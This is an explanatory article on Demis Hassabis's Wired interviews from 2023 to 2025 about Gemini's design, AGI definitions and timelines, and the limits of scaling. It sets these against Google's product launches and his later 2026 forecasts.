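# Demis Hassabis's interviews with Wired on Gemini, AGI and safety, 2023–2025

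## Which interviews did Hassabis give Wired, and when?

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and entrepreneur. He co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in London in 2010 and ran it until August 2026, for most of that time as part of Google. Between June 2023 and June 2025, while Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind, the technology magazine Wired published at least six pieces based on interviews with him. The first appeared while Google was still developing Gemini, its family of AI models, and the last a year and a half after Gemini's launch. The interviews covered Gemini, how such models might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people's general abilities, how long that might take, and how a company can release AI quickly and still keep it safe.

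Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Definitions vary, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little without one. At the 2024 Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona, Hassabis defined it as a system able to do almost any mental task that people can, according to AI Business' *Google DeepMind CEO on AGI, OpenAI and Beyond*. He used humans as the reference point because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. He said AGI might be obvious when it appeared, or it might take a lot of testing to establish. One test would be whether a system passed a certain threshold on every one of thousands of tasks that people do. Adding more tasks would make testers surer that they had covered the whole range. A system with a few stubborn weaknesses would meet Hassabis's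 definition but fail this test, because the definition requires only "almost any" task.

### Hassabis and DeepMind

Hassabis grew up in North London and had reached master standard in chess by the age of 13, with a rating of 2300. At 17 he co-designed *Theme Park*, a simulation game that sold several million copies, and was its lead programmer. He then earned a computer science degree at Cambridge, worked on the AI of the game *Black & White*, and in 1998 founded a games studio, Elixir, which closed in 2005.

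After Elixir, Hassabis went back to university and completed a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London in 2009. In 2007, he and three colleagues had reported that patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, also could not imagine themselves in new experiences. He later generalised the finding into the idea of a "simulation engine of the mind", which imagines events so that a person can plan for them. In Barcelona in 2024, he listed planning, memory and the use of tools among the things that AI systems of the day lacked.

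Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI business, as Gizmodo noted in 2026. The company's early work was on games. In 2013 it announced a program that learned to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen. The program used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward for good results. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $400 million, according to press reports.

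Two later systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold, made the laboratory famous. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go, four games to one. It combined reinforcement learning with tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In 2021 Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up Isomorphic Labs to apply this line of work to drug discovery, and Hassabis has led that company too.

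### ChatGPT and the merger with Google Brain

None of these systems was a chatbot. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (one trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next), to the public. Google had no comparable product on the market. By January 2023 it had called in its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help it respond. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the AI team inside Google Research, to form Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. Google previewed Gemini the following month.

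In Barcelona, Hassabis explained how Google had fallen behind. He said most of the major AI innovations of the previous decade had come from Google Research, Google Brain and DeepMind. OpenAI had taken those ideas, applied a Silicon Valley "hacker mentality" and scaled them up as fast as it could. Google had thought such systems needed to be "100 times more accurate" before release, because they confidently stated falsehoods. It had also expected them to have narrower uses, among scientists and other specialists. OpenAI released its system anyway, and millions of people found it useful. Hassabis said the public had proved willing to use "slightly messier systems", and AI Business attributed the merger to the resulting change in outlook. He said the merger was meant to pool computing power and engineers "to build the biggest possible things we can".

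Hassabis's Barcelona account, in which Google made the inventions but held back out of concern for accuracy, is favorable to Google, and he gave it as an executive whose company had lost its lead. It leaves out a commercial motive for holding back. A chatbot that answers questions directly competes with the search pages on which Google sells advertising. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) refers to this problem in its title. An innovator's dilemma is the position of a firm whose new product threatens its old one. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," Hassabis told the magazine. Google could have held back for both reasons.

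### The change of role in August 2026

Hassabis led the merged unit for a little over three years, and all six Wired pieces appeared during that time. On August 5, 2026, he stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president, reporting to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years and had started its deep learning team. He now oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams.

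Pichai and Hassabis explained the change in staff notes they published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing a role in which Hassabis could give his full attention to the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture" and that he thought AGI was close. He continues to lead Isomorphic Labs and to advise Kavukcuoglu.

Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the announcement came at a difficult time for Google. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, was months behind its June target. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had gone to OpenAI, and Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced on the same day that he was leaving after 27 years, and Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%. Pichai mentioned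 "areas where we need to improve" in his note. These problems don't establish that Google pushed Hassabis out. Nolan described the move as formalising a shift away from day-to-day management, which is consistent with Hassabis's note telling staff that Kavukcuoglu and the other leads had been in charge of Gemini "for a while". Hassabis was the executive responsible for Gemini when he spoke to Wired, but he no longer is, so his remarks are better evidence of what Google DeepMind's leader thought then than of the unit's policy now.

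### The six pieces

| Date | Interviewer | Headline | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26, 2023 | Will Knight | "Google DeepMind's CEO Says Its Next Algorithm Will Eclipse ChatGPT" | Gemini in development, two months after the merger |
| December 6, 2023 | Will Knight | "Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Says Gemini Is a New Breed of AI" | Launch of Gemini |
| February 2024 (day unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | "Google's AI Boss Says Scale Only Gets You So Far" | The month in which Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro |
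| December 11, 2024 | Unconfirmed | "Google Reveals Gemini 2, AI Agents, and a Prototype Personal Assistant" | Announcement of Gemini 2 |
| May 20, 2025 | Will Knight | "Google's AI Boss Says Gemini's New Abilities Point the Way to AGI" | Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference |
| June 4, 2025 | Steven Levy | "Google DeepMind's CEO Thinks AI Will Make Humans Less Selfish" | No product launch; two weeks after the conference |

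In the headlines, "scale", or scaling, means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). An "agent" is an AI system that plans and takes actions as well as answering questions.

Knight, who covers AI for Wired, wrote at least three of the six. Only the June 2025 interview is certainly by Levy, a veteran writer at the magazine. Readers may credit him with more partly because AI Business illustrated its report on the Barcelona event with a photograph of him beside Hassabis. That conversation was a conference session, not a Wired article. It took place in February 2024, the same month as Wired's third piece, according to a caption in Albergotti's *Demis Hassabis on what’s next after his Nobel Prize* (2025). Six is a minimum, because Wired follows Google closely and may well have quoted Hassabis in other pieces, either between these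 dates or after June 2025.

Four of the six interviews coincided with something Google was promoting. On December 6, 2023, Hassabis spoke to Wired about Gemini and signed the company's launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini* (2023), with Pichai. An executive on launch day has reason to stress what is new and pass over what is unfinished. The first and last interviews were somewhat different. In June 2023 Google had no finished model to promote, although it did have a rival to respond to, and Levy's interview did not accompany a launch.

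### What the different formats can show

Levy's piece is a question-and-answer interview, and the February 2024 piece seems to be one too. The other four are news reports that quote Hassabis.

A question-and-answer text keeps each reply next to the question that prompted it, so the reader can see whether Hassabis raised a subject himself or was asked about it, whether he answered or changed the subject, and what conditions he attached. Magazines usually trim such texts, so even in this format, the absence of a remark is weak evidence that he didn't make it. A news report is good evidence of the words it quotes and when he said them, but much poorer evidence of what he emphasized, because the writer decides which sentences to keep and which to build the article around.

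The audio edition of WIRED's June 2023 piece, *Google DeepMind's CEO Says Its Next Algorithm Will Eclipse ChatGPT*, has a one-line summary that mentions techniques from AlphaGo. The headline sounds like a boast, but Hassabis is more guarded in the sentence quoted by The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4*. He said that one could think of Gemini "at a high level" as combining "some of the strengths" of systems like AlphaGo with the language abilities of large models. That sentence describes Gemini's design without comparing it to ChatGPT, so it leaves open whether "eclipse" was his word or an editor's.

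The same caution applies to everything quoted from these interviews below, because this account relies on other outlets' reports of them and not on the full texts in Wired. Those outlets selected from what Wired had already selected. They quote even the two question-and-answer pieces in separate excerpts, often without the questions, which loses most of the advantage of the format. A subject missing from the reports may still have come up in the interview.

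Google's own documents are reliable on what the company released and when, though they are also advertising. Hassabis's interviews with other outlets at about the same time can show what he thought in a given month, but not that he said it to Wired, and he may have put things differently to another interviewer.

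## What did Hassabis say Gemini would be, and what did it become?

In June 2023 Hassabis described Gemini to Wired as a cross between "AlphaGo-type systems" and a large language model. He hoped reinforcement learning and tree search would make Gemini better at planning and solving problems. He also promised "some new innovations" without describing them. According to The Decoder, he expected development and training to take several more months.

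### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go has far too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to check them all. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, put the number at more than a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) times that of chess. AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks. The policy network predicted which moves were worth considering, so the program could ignore most others. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program didn't have to follow every line of play to the end.

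DeepMind built and used the system in four steps:

1. Researchers trained the policy network on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%.
2. The program then played thousands of games against itself. Through reinforcement learning, it became more likely to make the kinds of moves that had led to wins.
3. Researchers used games of self-play to train the value network.
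4. In a match, AlphaGo simulated many continuations from the current position. The policy network proposed the moves and the value network evaluated the positions they led to. AlphaGo then played the move that had done best in the simulations. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search.

Learning and search each added strength. After step 2, the policy network could beat the best existing Go programs, which built enormous search trees, without using any search itself. With search added, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

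A large language model resembles the policy network after step 1, because it has learned from human examples to predict what comes next. On its own, it writes its answer one piece at a time and doesn't go back. A model that worked more like AlphaGo would try several lines of reasoning, estimate which were promising and abandon the rest before answering. It could drop an approach to a mathematics problem that wasn't working, or compare whole sequences of bookings for a trip before making the first one.

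This is harder to do with language than with Go. The rules of Go settle who has won, so every practice game produces a reliable reward, but nobody can score a summary or a piece of advice as reliably. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, because a computer can check a numerical answer or run the code. Go's rules also determine exactly what the board will look like after any move, whereas an assistant booking a flight can't predict a website's response with the same certainty.

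### The launch of Gemini 1.0

When Google launched Gemini on December 6, 2023, it instead emphasized that the model was multimodal, meaning it could process several kinds of data, such as text, images, audio and video. In the launch announcement, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that developers had usually trained a separate component for each kind of data and then combined them, whereas Google had trained Gemini on several kinds from the start.

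Gemini came in three sizes. Ultra was for the most complex tasks, Pro for a wide range of everyday ones, and Nano for phones. Pro went into Google's chatbot, Bard, on launch day, while Ultra was to follow early in 2024 after safety testing.

Google said Ultra had beaten the best previous results on 30 of 32 academic benchmarks. Its most prominent figure was 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which human experts score about 89.8%. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Ultra reached that score by working through each question 32 times and giving the consensus answer if enough attempts agreed. Otherwise, it gave a single answer without written-out reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.3% when Google tested it with 32 attempts. On the more usual form of the test, where a model sees five example questions and then answers once, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Ultra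 83.7%.

Ultra's lead on MMLU therefore depended on the method. It led by 53.2% to 52.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 59.4% to 56.8% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. The public couldn't yet use Ultra, and in *Multimodal AI puts on quite a show*, Lazzaro (2023) thought it was too early to draw full conclusions.

According to Wired's launch-day headline, Hassabis called Gemini "a new breed of AI". He was more tentative in a separate interview that week, Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*. Casey Newton asked him whether Gemini could do things that earlier language models couldn't, or was more of an evolution. "I think we will see some new capabilities," Hassabis replied, adding that testing Ultra was partly meant to find them. He didn't name any. He said he was most interested in using Gemini as a science assistant that could read papers and interpret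 their graphs.

Newton also asked about planning, the ability Hassabis had stressed in June. Hassabis said it was "in our heritage" at DeepMind and that Google was "pushing hard" on it, and Pichai added that "those are innovations to come". Later in the interview, Hassabis listed planning among the "critical capabilities that current systems don't have". He described multimodality as a prerequisite, since an agent must understand its surroundings before it can act in them. By this account, Gemini 1.0 was a foundation for the system he had described to Wired. The launch announcement was less consistent, advertising "more advanced reasoning, planning, understanding" in Bard but then listing advances in planning and memory as work for future versions.

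### The demonstration video

Alongside the launch, Google released a video in which Gemini appeared to watch a person's hands and talk with the person in real time. The video had 1.6 million views when the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Gemini had responded to still frames and typed prompts. The voice in the video was reading those prompts aloud.

In one scene, the person squeezes a rubber duck, it squeaks, and Gemini identifies the material. Google had actually given Gemini a picture of the duck and a written note that it squeaked when squeezed. In another scene, Gemini appears to invent a game of guessing countries on a map, but Google had typed in the rules and examples of a correct and an incorrect answer.

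The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson pointed out the discrepancy, Deseret News (2023) reported. At a conference on December 11, Sissie Hsiao, the Google executive in charge of Bard, said "The video is completely real," according to Fortune (2023). She said that the prompts and responses were genuine and that Google had shortened some parts. Google had mentioned the faster responses in the video's description and explained the method in a blog post published at the same time.

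So anyone who read the post could learn what Google had done. But the video was appealing mostly because it seemed to show a live conversation, which hadn't happened, and the typed hints supplied some of the reasoning that viewers would have credited to Gemini. The following May, Google presented Project Astra, a prototype that could hold such a conversation.

### Gemini 2.0 and the turn to agents

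Google announced Gemini 2.0 on December 11, 2024, and Wired mentioned agents in its headline that day. In an interview for Axios' *Gemini 2.0 is the next chapter for Google AI*, Hassabis connected agents to DeepMind's early work on games. "We were always working towards agent-based systems," he said. He said that from the beginning those systems could plan and then carry out actions.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the first model in the new family. Hassabis explained in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (2024) that it could use tools such as Google Search, run code, and produce images and speech as well as text. Google also showed several prototypes built on it.

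Project Astra was a prototype "universal AI assistant" that testers used on Android phones. It could discuss what the phone's camera saw and look things up with Google Search, Lens and Maps. It remembered up to ten minutes of the current session and some of the user's earlier conversations. Google was about to try it on glasses too.

Project Mariner worked inside the Chrome browser. It interpreted what was on the screen, including text, images and forms, then typed, scrolled and clicked to complete a task for the user. It could act only in the active tab and asked the user to confirm sensitive steps such as a purchase. Mariner scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of complete tasks on real websites. Google called the score a record, but Hassabis wrote that Mariner was slow and not always accurate.

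Like DeepMind's game-playing systems, these prototypes were meant to pursue a goal through a series of actions. It's less clear that they used the same method. AlphaGo could simulate a move and then discard it, but an agent on a live website can't undo a purchase as easily. In his announcement, Hassabis credited Gemini 2.0 with better planning but described no search through possible actions.

### Deep Think, world models and "a transitory period"

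At Google I/O in May 2025, Hassabis told Wired that the way people worked with chatbots at the time was "a transitory period", as quoted in Windows Central's *Google DeepMind's CEO says Gemini's upgrades could lead to AGI*. He expected a universal assistant to follow, an AI that understands a person's situation and can plan and act for them on any device. Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, published at the time of the conference, set out how Gemini would become that assistant.

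The plan was to turn Gemini 2.5 Pro into a "world model", a system that could simulate its surroundings and predict the results of an action before taking it, "just as the brain does". This resembles the "simulation engine of the mind" from Hassabis's neuroscience research. AlphaGo could simulate games using the rules of Go, but an assistant has to learn a simulator for everyday life, and a world model would provide one.

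As early evidence, Google cited Gemini's simulations of natural environments, the grasp of physics in the video generator Veo, and Genie 2, which turns a single image into a 3D world that a user can explore. These examples show that Google's models could generate plausible scenes, but none shows Gemini using a simulation to choose between plans, which the assistant would need to do.

Other parts of the vision were further along. Google had moved some of Astra's abilities, including video understanding and screen sharing, into Gemini Live, the app's live conversation feature. American subscribers to a $250-a-month plan could now use Mariner to run up to ten tasks at once.

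Google also announced Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro for hard problems. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Deep Think produces several hypotheses in parallel and critiques them before settling on an answer. The mode sounded more like the system Hassabis had described two years earlier than anything else Google had announced for Gemini by then.

### How the June 2023 description held up

Google trained Gemini with reinforcement learning from the start, but not with the reward it gave AlphaGo, which was for winning games. For Gemini 1.0, people rated possible answers, and Google trained a reward model to predict their ratings. It then used reinforcement learning to steer Gemini towards answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT in much the same way, so this did not set Gemini apart.

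Search also appeared in December 2023, but in AlphaCode 2, a separate system for programming contests. One fine-tuned version of Gemini Pro generated a huge number of candidate programs and another picked the most promising, similar to how AlphaGo split work between its policy and value networks. However, AlphaCode 2 filtered and ranked candidate programs, whereas AlphaGo searched a tree move by move. According to *Gemini*, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 contest problems, against 25% for its predecessor. Bard's users got Gemini Pro without this search system.

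Gemini began to reason at length only a year later. The paper *Gemini 2.5* says past models answered "immediately following a user query". In December 2024 Google launched an experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to do more computation before answering. Gemini 2.5 had this ability built in. Google also devoted more computing power to reinforcement learning and focused more on "verifiable rewards", which come from results a computer can check. These rewards are much closer to the win or loss at the end of a game of Go.

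On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.0%, compared with 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google had changed many other things between the two models, so the gain can't all be attributed to thinking. But when the team let a single model think more, its accuracy also rose.

Nobody outside Google can confirm that Deep Think uses tree search. In its account of Deep Think, the team mentions parallel hypotheses but not a tree. Deep Think might branch and prune as AlphaGo did, or it might write several complete answers and compare them. Google hasn't said whether Deep Think uses anything like a value network to evaluate half-finished reasoning, and may have left such details out for competitive reasons.

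Hassabis's description fits Gemini 2.5 better than the model Google launched six months later. But he hadn't promised everything for the first version. The Decoder reported in June 2023 that Google was designing Gemini so that memory and planning could be added later.

### Gemini in late 2026

Google's flagship is now Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced it on September 30 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense, and Google made it generally available on October 13. According to The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026), it followed the cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was already months late when Hassabis changed roles. Argon can produce up to 1 million tokens (short pieces of text) in one go, compared with 64,000 for earlier models, so it can work on a task for much longer.

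When it was announced, Argon outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Google also said Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which covers finance, law, tax and coding, as reported in Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). These results put Gemini among the strongest models at the time, but not securely in the lead. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic.

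The turn to agents has gone furthest in programming. Google said that its engineers submitted over 35% more agent-written code with Argon and had to reverse nearly a third fewer changes. The Chrome team used it to finish months of restructuring work in weeks. However, agents haven't replaced chatbots. Google also offers Argon in the Gemini app, and Gemini had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*.

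## What did Hassabis say about the path to AGI and its timing?

Hassabis's forecasts depend on his demanding definition of AGI. On stage at Google I/O in May 2025, he said people were confusing two ideas, according to the transcript in Kantrowitz (2025), *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*. The first is what a typical person can do, which he called "typical human intelligence". He said reaching it would be a very important milestone for the economy and for products. The second, which he calls AGI, is everything the human brain can do "as an architecture". To qualify, a system would have to match the range of things that the best humans in history did with that kind of brain. His examples were Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie.

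A definition of AGI based on economic output measures how much paid work a system can do. Very little paid work requires a new theory of physics, so a system could meet this definition, and replace many workers, years before it met Hassabis's.

He also wants AGI to be consistent. He said in May 2025 that anyone could find an obvious flaw in a chatbot within minutes, such as a high-school maths problem it couldn't solve. A team of experts should need a couple of months to find one in an AGI system.

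The hardest requirement for AGI is invention. In an earlier interview with Kantrowitz's newsletter, Big Technology, apparently from early 2025, Hassabis asked whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented Go. He went further in an interview at Davos in January 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), saying that AGI would need all human cognitive abilities, "and I mean all". He said that proving a conjecture wouldn't be enough, because people also come up with the conjectures. He also included physical intelligence, such as an athlete's control of the body, which was not part of his Barcelona definition of "almost any" mental task.

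Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes an "Einstein Test" that Hassabis had proposed by October 2026. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, and the system might fail for lack of data.

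Kantrowitz objected at Davos that a system able to do all this would count as superintelligence. "Of course not," Hassabis replied, because individual humans had done these things. He reserved the word for abilities no human brain has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His answer works for each ability separately, but no individual has had all of them, and a single system with Einstein's physics and Mozart's music would be more capable than anyone who has ever lived.

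Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, counts as AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that it had become a marketing term. Hassabis had made the same complaint in January. His stricter definition is convenient for Google, since it means that no rival has reached AGI first, but he had said that AGI must be capable of invention long before Astra existed.

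### Why scale might not be enough

In February 2024, Wired ran the headline "Google's AI Boss Says Scale Only Gets You So Far". Hassabis gave his reasons at length that month in Patel's podcast interview, *Demis Hassabis*.

Hassabis described large models as predictors of the world. He said making them more accurate was "necessary, but probably insufficient" for AGI, because a system that can predict what follows from an action still has to decide which actions will achieve a goal. Google was working on adding planning mechanisms to do this, like those of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which taught itself Go and chess.

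Better prediction reduces the search needed for planning. Hassabis said that a traditional chess program might examine millions of possible moves before each decision, whereas AlphaZero examines tens of thousands of positions and a human grandmaster perhaps a few hundred. The grandmaster needs the least search because they have the best model of the game.

In May 2025 he used AlphaGo to show Kantrowitz how much planning adds. With its "thinking" turned off, AlphaGo played the first move it came up with, at roughly the level of a human master. Turning thinking on raised its Elo rating by more than 600 points, putting it far above the world champion. A player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97% against them. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had joined them on stage, said that matching this gain through training alone would take about 5,000 times as much training.

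Hassabis said that outside games, a model's errors can compound over a long plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all of a 100-step plan right only about 37% of the time. More scale would help by making each prediction better, which is one reason Hassabis wanted both.

Scaling is also difficult. Hassabis told Patel that a laboratory should scale up by at most about tenfold between generations, because engineers have to adjust the training recipe at each size. They can often predict a larger model's training loss, a measure of its errors during training, but a lower loss doesn't reliably improve mathematics or any other particular skill.

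The opposing view, the strong version of the "scaling hypothesis", is that enough computing power and broad enough data will produce general intelligence without another breakthrough. Hassabis himself gave some of the best evidence for it. He called large models "almost unreasonably effective", and said that five years earlier he would have thought they might need a new algorithm to learn abstract concepts. Instead, they had learned such concepts implicitly and picked up a surprising amount about the world from text alone. Supporters of scaling can argue that models will acquire planning and memory in the same way.

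Hassabis said nobody knew whether scaling would hit a limit, so Google should push it as hard as possible to find out. He described Google DeepMind's effort as roughly half scaling and half invention.

His position had barely changed by January 2026. He rejected the view, which he attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that large models are a dead end. For him, the only debate was whether they were "a key component or the only component" of AGI. He guessed that one or two big breakthroughs were still needed. Possible ones included better memory, more efficient use of context, long-term planning and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends. A chatbot can look up a fact, but doing so doesn't change the underlying model. Hassabis said nobody had solved continual learning yet.

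Hassabis's estimate of how many breakthroughs were missing had not fallen either. In May 2025, according to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030*, he expected to need a couple more, as he had the previous December, and thought the new reasoning models might be part of one. Eight months later he still expected one or two. The estimate stayed the same partly because there is no fixed standard for how large an advance must be to count as a "breakthrough". Hassabis also said that scaling up "involves innovation", so if a new training method gave Gemini better memory, both those who think scaling is enough and those who think breakthroughs are needed could cite it as support.

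### Forecasts from 2023 to 2026

According to *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025), Hassabis told Levy in June 2025 that Google DeepMind was "dead on track" and that AGI was five to ten years away, which would be between mid-2030 and mid-2035. He had also told Patel that a plan from 2010, which he described as "a 20-year project", was "on track". That project would end in 2030.

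He reportedly gave Levy odds of about 50%, a figure missing from Burleigh's article. A 50% chance "in five to ten years" has at least three possible meanings:

- **Even odds by the end of the range.** AGI is as likely as not by mid-2035. The other half of the probability lies later, or AGI never arrives.
- **Even odds of landing inside the range.** The other half is split between earlier and later dates. If Hassabis gave a 10% chance to AGI before mid-2030, and the chance was spread evenly across the range, the total would reach 50% in mid-2034.
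- **An uncertain midpoint.** The date by which AGI is as likely as not falls somewhere between 2030 and 2035, and he doesn't know where.

Two weeks earlier, someone had asked Hassabis and Brin whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said just before, and Hassabis said just after. A best guess of about 2031 fits the third meaning most easily. But the question offered only two choices, so Hassabis may have meant little more than "not before 2030".

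In his best-known statements of 2026, Hassabis gave no date for AGI. He closed Google I/O in May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity." The singularity usually means a point at which machines irreversibly surpass people, but Hassabis told Semafor that he meant an era. At Stanford the same week, in a talk published by McDowell (2026), he said it was the era around the arrival of AGI, and that people would recognise the foothills when they looked back in ten years. In August he described AGI as "close at hand", according to the news agency ANI's *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026).

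He did give dates elsewhere that May. He told Axios that AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). At Stanford he said 2030, plus or minus a year (the automated transcript has "20, 30"). He gave the earliest forecast of the period at a Wall Street Journal conference eight weeks before the first Wired piece, as Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*. The table adds each range to the date when Hassabis gave it.

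| Date | Forecast | Implied arrival | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2, 2023 | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | By 2033, possibly much sooner | Bove |
| February 2024 | Wouldn't be surprised by "AGI-like systems within the next decade" | By 2034 | Patel |
| Early 2025 (approximate) | "probably three to five years away" | 2028–2030 | Big Technology |
| May 20, 2025 | Just after 2030; also "a 5 to 10 year timescale" | 2030–2035 | Axios; Kantrowitz |
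| June 4, 2025 (Wired) | Five to ten years; "dead on track" | 2030–2035 | Burleigh |
| January 2026 | "five to ten years away" | 2031–2036 | Kantrowitz |
| May 2026 | Four years or sooner; 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 | Axios; McDowell |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

The midpoint of the range Hassabis gave Wired is the end of 2032. In January 2026 he repeated "five to ten years", which moved the midpoint back to mid-2033 only because seven months had passed. By October the midpoint was spring 2029, about four years earlier than in January. That shift is too large to be a change of wording, and Hassabis acknowledged it, saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

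The midpoint of Hassabis's early 2025 forecast is also around early 2029. He then gave later dates for a year before returning to roughly his original estimate. On the 20VC podcast in 2026, he said his assessment hadn't changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Legg's prediction points to 2030, which falls within most of Hassabis's ranges, but the January 2026 range begins after that year and the October range ends before it.

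The October forecast came from a Wall Street Journal profile, which said Hassabis had estimated three to five years until AGI earlier in 2026. Kanchwala noted that other outlets had reported longer ranges from Davos and a February summit in India. Kantrowitz's Davos transcript supports those reports, so the profile understates how much Hassabis's forecast changed during the year.

In May he said he had become more confident because agents had started to be useful, coding was "starting to work properly", and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. Several developments had also come together sooner than he had expected. He didn't say, however, that any system could yet invent a theory as Einstein had. His definition of AGI may also have become slightly easier to meet, since Kanchwala's account of the October version covers human cognitive abilities but doesn't mention the physical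 intelligence he had added in January.

### Abundance, selfishness and jobs

Hassabis told Levy that "if everything goes well", AGI should bring "radical abundance". It would solve what he calls root-node problems, whose solutions make many other advances possible. His examples were curing diseases, extending healthy life and finding new sources of energy. People would then "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", he said, adding, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030."

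That date is hard to reconcile with his forecast for AGI. Five years from June 2025 is June 2030, so AGI would have to arrive at the very start of his range and transform energy and spaceflight within months. If it arrived just after 2030, as he had said on stage, colonization would begin before the technology meant to make it possible. Perhaps he meant that the era of abundance would begin around 2030, with space travel coming later. Burleigh's headline, which has people colonizing the galaxy "in 2030", is the least plausible reading.

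His later predictions about space travel are easier to defend. In February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that AI could find new materials for fusion or solar power, which would eventually allow people to explore the galaxy. At Stanford in May he gave "the next 10, 20, 30 years" for travelling to the stars and using the resources of the solar system, or roughly 2036 to 2056. So he pushed back his date for space travel in the same year that he brought his date for AGI closer. Even 2056 is optimistic for reaching another star. The nearest is more than four light-years away, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take over 40 years to get there.

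The claim about selfishness comes from Wired's headline, "Google DeepMind's CEO Thinks AI Will Make Humans Less Selfish". Burleigh didn't report the argument behind it, but Hassabis made a possibly related one at Stanford. He said that existing economic systems all assume scarcity, where one person's gain is often another's loss. With AGI, he said, humanity could live in a "non-zero sum world" for the first time and would need a new kind of economics.

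People who have enough may well compete less over food or energy, but they could still compete over status, political power and desirable land, which new energy sources wouldn't make plentiful. The abundance would also have to be shared. Hassabis said at Stanford that the benefits mustn't go to only a few people, companies or nations, and that society needed concrete answers about how to share them. If sharing requires new institutions, people would have to agree to give something up before abundance could make them more generous.

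Hassabis told Levy that new technologies generally lead to new jobs that are "actually better", and that AI tools would make people "a little bit superhuman". He said some work would stay with humans because other humans prefer it that way, and gave the example of nursing, where patients value empathy. He also said he hadn't seen much of an outcry about AI taking jobs.

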